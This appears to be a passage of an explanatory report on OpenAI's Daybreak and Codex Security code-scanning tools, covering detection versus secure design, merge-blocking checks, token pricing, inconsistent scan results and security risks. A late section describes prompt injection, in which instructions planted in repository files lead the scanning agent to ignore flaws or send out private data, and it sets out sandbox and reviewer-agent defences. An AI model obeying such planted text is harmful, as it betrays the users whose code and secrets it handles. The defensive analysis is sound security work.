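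SQL injection happens when a program pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database runs part of that text as an instruction. A company can prevent most of it by letting developers reach the database only through functions that send the visitor's text separately from the command.

The login redirect from the earlier sections has a similar solution. The server could accept a short name such as `account` in `redirect_url`, instead of a path, and look up the address in its own list of pages. An attacker could still send `/%2Fexample.com`, but the server would find no page with that name. The team wouldn't have to write a pattern or think about decoding, but it would have to keep the list up to date, and links to individual orders or documents would need more work.

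CISA's description is based on what the customer has to do. Customers never have to act on a flaw that the team catches before merging it, but if the team ships the flaw and repairs it quickly, customers still have to install the fix. The PHP case showed how many don't or can't. Catching a flaw before merging it therefore gives customers much the same benefit as never writing it.

A simple formula shows how the three kinds of work combine. Suppose developers write *r* flaws a year, review catches a share *c* of them before the merge, and each remaining flaw survives for an average of *T* years until its fix is running. If these values stay the same for long enough, the number of flaws in the live software at any time is

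*N* = *r* × (1 − *c*) × *T*

Prevention lowers *r*, early detection raises *c*, and faster repair lowers *T*. The numbers below are invented.

| Change | *r* | *c* | *T* | *N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 5 | 100 |
| A better design halves the new flaws | 10 | 0 | 5 | 50 |
| Review catches 60 percent | 20 | 0.6 | 5 | 40 |
| Repair cuts survival to one year | 20 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| All three | 10 | 0.6 | 1 | 4 |

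The last row is too optimistic if the same model does both the review and the later scans. The model is likely to miss the same flaws in the scans that it missed in the review, so those flaws would survive longer than the average.

### Where each tool fits

In its guide for developers, OpenAI suggests using ChatGPT to prepare a threat model for a new feature and compare ways of dealing with the risks. A team can do this before it writes any code, when the design is still easy to change. For the login form, the team might record in the threat model that strangers control `redirect_url`, and then decide to use page names instead.

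Codex Security drafts its own threat model from existing code, so that threat model comes too late to influence the original design. The command-line tool can also read a team's architecture documents and security policies during a scan, so it can check the code against rules the team set during planning. The tutorial *How to scan your code with the Codex Security CLI* recommends concrete rules over general requests to find bugs, such as a rule that a site must verify the signature on every payment notification before acting on it.

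| Daybreak tool | When the team uses it | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model for a planned feature | Before writing code | Prevention |
| Pre-commit hook | Before recording a change | Early detection |
| Pull request review | Before merging a change | Early detection |
| Scan in an automated build | Usually before merging | Early detection |
| Repository scan and backlog triage | After merging | Faster repair |
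| Defense Factory | After merging | Faster repair |
| Patch the Planet | Mostly after merging | Faster repair |

Patch the Planet also leaves projects with fuzzing tools and automatic checks that can catch later mistakes.

Once a developer installs the pre-commit hook on their computer, it scans their changes each time they try to commit. By default, it blocks the commit if it finds a high-severity flaw or if the scan fails. This is the earliest automatic check Daybreak offers, but it delays every commit. The tutorial advises trying the hook on a real project before making it a team's default. Git lets developers skip hooks, so a team can't rely on this one as its only safeguard.

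On GitHub, a developer can request a review by writing `@codex security review` in a comment on a pull request. Teams can also have reviews start automatically when a pull request is opened or after every push. Anyone who can see the pull request can read the review's comments. In a public project, attackers could therefore learn about a flaw in released code that the reviewer noticed while checking the change.

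OpenAI's *Scan code changes for security* recommends the plugin's change-only scan for code that handles logins, permissions, file access or secrets. It advises asking for findings first and leaving fixes to a separate task.

### Blocking a merge

The command-line tool can run as a test in continuous integration (CI), a system that automatically builds and tests each proposed change. By default it only reports its findings, but a team can set a severity at which the test fails. The tool then returns exit code 1 if a completed scan contains a finding at or above that severity. It returns 2 if the scan failed or didn't finish, so a team doesn't mistake an incomplete scan for a clean one. The repository's settings determine whether a failed test blocks the merge.

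Codex Security would probably rate the login redirect as low severity, so a test that fails only on high-severity findings would let it through. A team could lower the severity threshold, but it would then have to deal with many more findings, including false ones, before it could merge anything.

OpenAI's *Review code changes for security* tells teams to start with advisory comments and make the check compulsory only after they have adjusted the prompt and reviewed the results. Its GitHub example gives the review job read-only access to the repository. A separate job posts the comment and never receives the model's API key.

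The example also skips pull requests from forks, the copies of a repository that outside contributors usually work in. This presumably protects the key, since a stranger's pull request could contain code to steal it. But an open-source project that copied the example unchanged would not automatically review most code from outside contributors.

Mitch Ashley, an analyst at the Futurum Group, argues in *OpenAI Open Sources Codex Security CLI for the Merge Path* that teams shouldn't let the tool block merges until OpenAI shows that repeated scans of the same code give sufficiently consistent findings. If the findings vary too much, a developer whose change fails could rerun the scan and might pass without fixing anything.

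### Does early review reduce the flaws that ship?

OpenAI has published figures on whether review changes what developers merge, but they concern its general code reviewer, which looks for bugs of every kind. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that the reviewer commented on 36 percent of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely in the cloud. Of those comments, 46 percent led the pull request's author to change the code, compared with 53 percent for pull requests written by people.

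So about half the comments had an effect before the merge, but fewer may have prevented a bug, because an author may accept a harmless suggestion to save time, especially if Codex makes the change. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, also say they have seen fewer merged changes that later needed a bug fix. This result matters most, but they give no figure for it and no comparison with teams that didn't use the reviewer.

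They deliberately made the reviewer miss more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a noisy tool. They want a comment to appear only if its expected benefit is positive:

P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm > 0

Suppose a developer needs 10 minutes to check a comment, and a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes' worth of time and trust. If catching a real bug now saves 100 minutes later, the comment is worth posting when it has more than a 25 percent chance of being right. If it saves only 30 minutes, the chance has to be above 60 percent.

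The best threshold for a reviewer therefore depends on how much more a late fix costs than an early one. People often claim that it costs a hundred times as much. ebnsina.vercel.app's *Secure Code Review*, a lesson in an online course, uses that figure to compare code review with a factory's quality control. The lesson offers an analogy rather than a measurement, so a team can't use it to set the threshold.

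No single multiplier could be right for all software, because catching a flaw early is worth far more in software that other people install. A company that updates its website several times a day might fix the login redirect after release with the same few lines of code, plus some time checking whether anyone had exploited it. The PHP repair, by contrast, took more than two months and left website owners around the world with work to do.

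Early review also has to find the flaw. In the study by Yang and colleagues, Codex Security caught fewer newly introduced vulnerabilities than plain Codex did. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer recovered a smaller share of known bugs in Codex's code than in human code. They suggest that AI-written code may be harder to check. Another possible reason is that the same underlying model wrote and reviewed the code, so it could miss the same bugs both times. This weakness matters more as AI-written code becomes more common.

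#### Flaws that were only days old

OpenAI's clearest example of catching flaws early is in Chrome's V8 engine, where it found five exploitable flaws. V8's developers fixed three within days of introducing them. By contrast, the flaw that OpenAI's models found in OpenBSD had been in the code for 23 years.

In the formula's terms, the V8 work reduced *T* to days for those three flaws, but it didn't stop them from entering the code. Chrome's new code normally goes through test versions before most people receive it, so the fixes may have arrived before the flaws could do much harm. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of the three had reached a regular release.

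Three flaws are also too few to estimate what share of new flaws the model finds. OpenAI would also need to know how many exploitable flaws V8's developers introduced over the same period, including those nobody has found yet. Still, the example shows a model can find serious flaws in recent changes to software that experts watch closely. The same search could presumably run on changes before developers merge them.

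### The five-step loop

By autumn, OpenAI had dropped "resilient by design" from its main Daybreak page. OpenAI now presents defence as a continuous five-step loop, which it also uses for its own systems.

| Step | What happens | For the login redirect |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Agents list the company's systems and link each exposed address to its code and owners | They record that strangers can reach the login server |
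| Discovery | Agents scan the code and add reports from other tools | They suspect that decoding after the check is unsafe |
| Dynamic validation | Agents run the software and try to reproduce the flaw | They log in with `/%2Fexample.com` |
| Ownership assignment | Agents find who is responsible and assign the issue | They send it to the login team |
| Verified remediation | Agents prepare a patch, people review and deploy it, and someone retests the live system | The test logins no longer lead to another site |

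Dynamic validation is stricter here than in the plugin. OpenAI counts a flaw as validated only after an agent has reproduced it, no matter how vulnerable the code looks.

All five steps read and add to a shared SECURITY.md file. It holds the project's security policy and findings from earlier passes, including the system's layout, its owners, evidence from past investigations and existing checks. This lets the next pass concentrate on recent changes and unresolved risks. For the redirect, the file might include a rule that users must stay on the company's site after login, and a later scan could apply that rule to a new login page. A mistake in the file would also carry over to later scans.

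OpenAI built its own version of the loop after an internal emergency effort involving more than 250 people across over 100 service areas. Participants closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Agents identified 37 percent of all findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5 percent by running the software. After this validation, the false-positive rate was 0.81 percent, and OpenAI later rolled back 0.53 percent of the fixes.

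The rollback rate is encouraging, although it counts only problems serious enough for someone to undo the fix. OpenAI doesn't give the number of findings or fixes behind these percentages. It also doesn't say how many of the findings that agents failed to reproduce were real.

Follow-up checks showed that some fixes had been merged but weren't yet running everywhere, even though OpenAI controls its own servers. OpenAI expanded its checks of live systems but kept automatic reopening of issues switched off while it worked out how to allow for normal deployment delays.

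These results concern repair, and the loop starts with an inventory of existing systems. The only part that comes close to design is in the last step, when agents can propose "security hardening", which could include replacing a fragile method instead of correcting one use of it. OpenAI treats hardening as optional and hasn't published how often teams accept the proposals.

### What a change of language can do

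Memory errors are the best-known flaws that a design choice can prevent. C and C++ allow buffer overflows like the one in GnuTLS. In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the compiler normally rejects such code or the program stops before the overflow happens. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), written with the National Security Agency, calls these languages the most comprehensive protection against memory errors.

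According to CISA's *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps*, memory problems account for two-thirds of the reported vulnerabilities in memory-unsafe languages. A project that prevented all of them by changing language would have about a third as many reported vulnerabilities, if nothing else changed. A reviewer would have to catch two of every three flaws across all changes to have the same effect. But the two-thirds figure doesn't measure what happened to projects that switched, and a rewrite can introduce new bugs.

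Moving a large C or C++ codebase to a memory-safe language can also take years and cost a great deal, according to Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*. The article also criticises CISA for not explaining why years of voluntary pledges have achieved less than the agency hoped. Scanning and patching existing code can start at once, which matters when attackers have access to similar models.

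A new language would not fix the login redirect or the session flaw from the first section, and it would not always prevent memory errors. In August, OpenAI described a flaw, CVE-2026-15903, in the compiler that V8 uses to turn JavaScript into fast machine code. The compiler wrongly skipped a safety check when it converted values to whole numbers, so a missing value could become an unexpectedly large number. If a program then used that number as a position in a list, the compiler could assume it was within range and leave out the check that would have caught it. An attacker could then read or overwrite other parts of memory. The same logic error would produce unsafe machine code even if Google had written the compiler in Rust.

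V8's heap sandbox fits the phrase "resilient by design". It confines the damage from a memory error to one area, so an attacker generally needs a second vulnerability to get out. GPT-5.6-Cyber found both vulnerabilities, which let Google repair a defence that would otherwise have failed.

Daybreak's product list in late November included no tool for moving code to a safer language or for removing a class of flaw across a codebase. Codex is a general coding agent, so a team could ask it to do either, but the team would have to run the project itself.

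### Is scanning new code still only detection?

Someone could object that Daybreak's early checks don't build security in, because a developer or an AI agent has to write the flaw before a scanner can find it. If another developer makes the same mistake, the scanner has to detect it again. By contrast, a list of permitted pages protects the login form even when nobody is looking for flaws. The Secure by Design guide from CIS, a nonprofit that publishes security standards, and the industry group SAFECode treats secure design and vulnerability remediation as separate considerations.

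OpenAI could reply that feedback during development changes what a team merges, and the figures from its code reviewer support this. Users are equally safe from a flaw whether the team removes it before release or never writes it. The objection is stronger over the long run, because the protection lasts only as long as the team keeps scanning and the model keeps detecting flaws.

A comment might also help with prevention by teaching a developer to avoid the mistake next time, but OpenAI has published no evidence on this. A coding agent may not remember the comment when it starts its next task, so someone would have to write the lesson into a file such as AGENTS.md.

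The result also depends on what the team does with a finding. If Codex Security reports unsafe redirects on ten pages, the team can merge ten small patches, or it can write one safe redirect function and add a build rule that rejects redirects made any other way. Codex's instructions favour a shared fix when several pages already use the same function. Creating that function and requiring every future page to use it is a design decision that Daybreak leaves to the team.

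## What does it cost to run, and what new risks does it bring?

Daybreak's early checks help only while a team keeps scanning, so scans are a recurring expense. OpenAI charges for the cloud version of Codex Security by the number of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) that the model reads and writes. OpenAI opened the preview in March 2026 with a month of free use. By November, it was asking existing customers to opt in to paid use. Scanning pauses if a customer's funds run out, and new commits presumably go unexamined until someone adds more.

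### A worked example

Models cost more per token for output than for input. Input adds up quickly because an agent usually resends its earlier work to the model at each step, including the files it has read and what its commands printed.

The table below uses the prices that eesel AI's *GPT-5.6-Cyber pricing* lists for OpenAI's three general-purpose GPT-5.6 models after a price cut on 30 July. The amounts of text are assumptions:

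- A standard scan of a repository reads 4 million tokens and writes 300,000.
- A change-only scan uses a tenth as much.
- A deep scan costs the same as six standard scans, with nothing extra for combining the results.
- The scans use no cached input, which OpenAI prices separately, and incur no surcharges.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Change-only scan | Standard scan | Deep scan |
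|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $2.90 | $29.00 | $174.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2 / $12 | $1.16 | $11.60 | $69.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.12 | $1.16 | $6.96 |

At these rates, a team that checks 200 pull requests a month with Sol would pay $580.

The research firm Forrester thinks a scan of a large company's repository could use millions of tokens (*OpenAI's Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model*). *Codex Security CLI Goes Open Source* (2026) estimates that a full scan of a medium-sized codebase with Sol can cost several dollars, so $29 may be high for a project that size. Sol was the command-line tool's default model in August. The general Codex tool had moved to GPT-6.1 Sol by November, according to the *Complete Codex CLI reference*, so a team should check which model its scanner uses before relying on these prices.

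### Time and deep scans

According to OpenAI, a first cloud scan takes hours or days, depending on the repository's size, the project's build time and the number of findings that go to validation. Later scans are usually faster because they mainly cover new commits.

Deep scans cost more because each worker completes an entire standard scan. Running several workers at once shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the cost. OpenAI's sample settings for the command-line tool allow up to 40 runs over 96 hours, though the scan stops early if four runs in a row find nothing new. In the example above, 40 runs with Sol would cost $1,160.

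Each extra run also tends to find less. If a single run has a 30 percent chance of finding a particular flaw, the sixth run costs as much as the first but adds only about 5 percentage points to the chance of finding it.

### Why the cost limit isn't a cap

Users of the command-line tool can set a cost limit for a scan. The tool estimates the cost as it runs and stops the scan, including its workers, once the estimate passes the limit. The bill can still exceed the limit because requests already in progress can finish, and by default up to eight workers can run alongside the main agent. The estimate also excludes fees and surcharges. Comparing the results with earlier findings can take one more model request, even when the user has set a limit.

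OpenAI tells users to treat the spending limit as an estimate, although *Codex Security CLI Goes Open Source* calls it a hard ceiling. In a bulk scan, the limit applies separately to each attempt on each repository. With 100 repositories, three attempts each and a $25 limit, a company could spend about $7,500.

A low limit can also block a safe change. If a scan runs out of budget, the tool returns the exit code for an incomplete or failed scan, which a merge check would normally treat as a failure.

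*Codex Security CLI Goes Open Source* (2026) mentions early users whose 50-minute scans used half of a weekly quota and then failed, with no way to resume. OpenAI has since added a way to resume interrupted deep scans without repeating completed work. *OpenAI Open-Sourced Its Security Scanner* suggests starting with one small repository and setting a hard spending limit outside the tool.

### Forrester's criticism

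Forrester objected to the pricing soon after Daybreak's launch. Companies usually pay for code security tools by the developer, application or project, so they can predict the bill. With token pricing, the bill depends on how much work the agents do, and Forrester complained that OpenAI doesn't clearly show the cost before subagents start.

Forrester also expects large companies to keep paying for their existing tools. It suggests they could spend between $250,000 and more than $2 million on Daybreak for each "major repo footprint", plus fees for OpenAI's deployment engineers. Forrester doesn't explain how it reached those figures. At the worked example's cost per scan, $250,000 would pay for about 8,600 standard scans with Sol, so token use alone would cost that much only with enormous repositories or very frequent scans.

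The complaint about predictability is stronger. The research firm Gartner raised it about OpenAI's products in general in a July webinar, *OpenAI’s Shift to Usage-Based Pricing Drives Risk of Exploding Costs* (2026).

OpenAI has since made some costs lower or easier to see. In July it cut Terra's price by 20 percent and Luna's by 80 percent, but did not change Sol's. The command-line tool now records each scan's token use and estimated cost. It can also use other companies' models, including Anthropic's, though a cheaper model may find fewer flaws. The $1 billion subsidy programme will help customers who qualify.

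OpenAI still charges by the token. It says the customer's agreement sets the rates for Business and Enterprise plans, so a company's bill may not match the published API prices.

### When two scans disagree

OpenAI warns that a scan can give different results even with the same settings. Trilogy AI lists possible causes, including the model, the reasoning effort, the state of the repository, the context the user supplied and the way tools ran. A team can keep many of these constant by scanning the same commit with the same model and plugin version. But a model's text generation is also partly random, and a small difference early in a scan can lead an agent to different files.

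OpenAI had a related problem during its internal security effort, when severity ratings varied with the instructions agents received. It responded by keeping versions of its prompts and severity rules and testing them repeatedly.

This variation weakens a check that blocks merges. Suppose a change contains a serious flaw that each scan has a 70 percent chance of reporting. The check would let the change through 30 percent of the time. If the developer could run it three times and needed only one pass, that chance would rise to about 66 percent (1 − 0.7³). A developer might do this innocently, because programmers often rerun tests that seem to fail at random.

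A sensible rule is that a clean rerun doesn't cancel an earlier finding. The command-line tool helps by matching findings that have the same root cause. When it compares two scans, it labels each finding as new, persisting, reopened, resolved or unknown. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security TypeScript SDK*, the results can also include open findings from earlier scans and show which of them the latest scan confirmed.

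A team could use that list to keep a change blocked until someone deals with the finding. It would probably have to write this check itself, because the built-in one appears to use only the current scan. It would also have to save the scan history between jobs, because the tool keeps it in a local database and many build systems start each job on a fresh machine. The tool can also match findings incorrectly, because it may rely on a model to judge whether two findings have the same cause.

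### How much assurance a clean report gives

A scan may report no flaws because it never examined the code that contains them. Each scan with the command-line tool therefore produces a coverage file, which lists what the agent reviewed, excluded and deferred, and any open questions. The file also includes a coverage rating of complete, partial or unknown. A deep scan that reaches its time limit can still return a report, so OpenAI tells users to check this rating before treating the scan as complete.

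*How to scan your code with the Codex Security CLI* warns that an empty report doesn't show that the code is safe if the scan skipped an important service. "Complete" means only that the scan recorded full coverage of the area the user selected, and the model can still miss a flaw in a file it has read.

A clean report makes it less likely that a service has a serious flaw, but doesn't rule it out. In an invented example, 20 of a company's 100 services contain a serious flaw. A scan with complete coverage detects 60 percent of these flaws and raises no false alarms, so it flags 12 services and gives the other 88 a clean report. Eight of those 88, or about 9 percent, still have a serious flaw.

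If partial coverage halves the detection rate, the scan flags only six services, and 14 of the 94 clean reports (about 15 percent) are wrong. A clean report lowers the risk in both cases, but not enough to justify skipping other checks on a service that handles payments.

### Text that misleads the agent

Strangers may have written some of the text that Codex Security reads in a repository. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is examining as text, and it can confuse the two. An attacker could exploit this by putting text that looks like an instruction in a comment, a document or a library that the project includes. This attack is called prompt injection.

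The text might be written to make the agent ignore a flaw or do something harmful, such as sending private data to another site. Codex uses files such as AGENTS.md and SECURITY.md as guidance, so reviewers should examine changes to them proposed by outside contributors as carefully as changes to the code.

OpenAI documents several defences for Codex. In the cloud, Codex works in an isolated container. During setup, the container can use the network to install the software the project needs and access any secrets the team has configured, such as passwords. OpenAI removes those secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline unless the team allows internet access. A misled agent therefore has less to steal and fewer ways to send it out.

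On a user's own computer, the default sandbox keeps Codex offline and lets it write only in the current workspace unless the user approves more access. Even within the workspace, Codex can't change the project's Git records or its own settings. Users can turn on network access and restrict it to particular sites, but OpenAI warns that an agent with internet access could find and follow malicious instructions.

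The Codex Security command-line tool has weaker protection. It can read files elsewhere on the computer, and the programs it starts can inherit access tokens and cloud passwords from the user's environment. OpenAI tells users to start a scan with only the credentials that scan needs.

A reviewer agent, not a person, decides whether to approve the tool's requests for extra permissions. It checks them for signs of data theft, attempts to find credentials, lasting damage to security settings and destructive actions. It denies critical-risk requests, and the action doesn't run if the review fails or times out. But the reviewer also relies on a model, so an attacker might be able to mislead it too. Users can instead set the tool to deny every request.

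OpenAI advises using the command-line tool only on repositories the user trusts, which rules out checking an unfamiliar project before installing it. Anyone who still wants to do that would be safer using a separate machine or container with no valuable credentials.

These defences limit the damage a misled agent can do, but they don't make its findings more reliable. Even without network access or a password, a misled agent can still skip a file. This is another reason to keep a conventional static analysis tool, which has no language model to mislead.

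### The flaw in Codex

Attackers can also exploit ordinary flaws in the agent's own software. On 30 March 2026, researchers at the security company BeyondTrust disclosed a critical vulnerability in Codex. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026), it could have exposed the tokens that Codex used to access GitHub repositories. The tokens were short-lived, but an attacker could have used a stolen one until it expired.

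The vulnerability was a command injection, meaning that a program treated part of an untrusted text as a command. TechRadar's *'Not just development tools'* reports that OpenAI fixed it with better input checks, safer handling of text in commands and tighter controls on the tokens.

OpenAI built Codex Security on Codex, and the cloud version also needs access to customers' repositories, so the scanner gives attackers another target. OpenAI advises customers to start with a few repositories and a dedicated group of reviewers, especially while onboarding and sharing vulnerabilities take a fair amount of manual work. Starting with a few repositories may also limit what an attacker could reach through a similar flaw.

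### Findings as sensitive data

A report on an unpatched vulnerability can contain the affected code, its location and the steps to reproduce the flaw. An attacker who obtains it can skip searching for the flaw and much of the testing. A large company's collection of reports could show which of its systems are easiest to attack.

According to OpenAI, the plugin stores its findings on the user's computer, while Defense Factory runs its scans remotely. The command-line tool requires a results folder outside the repository, which helps prevent someone from accidentally publishing the report with the code. On macOS and Linux, if that folder already exists, it must also be private to the current user. Detailed logs need similar protection because they can contain source code and credentials.

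Even when the findings are stored locally, some code leaves the computer, because the model runs on a provider's servers and has to receive the code it examines. Teams can also have the command-line tool create an issue for each finding in Linear, a service for tracking work. Each issue includes source code and details of the vulnerability, which anyone with access to that Linear team or project may be able to read.

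The collection of scan results becomes more dangerous when a team finds flaws faster than it fixes them, as happened in Patch the Planet. Scanning less wouldn't make the software safer, since attackers could still find the same flaws. OpenAI recommends setting suitable permissions for the results and deciding how long to keep them.
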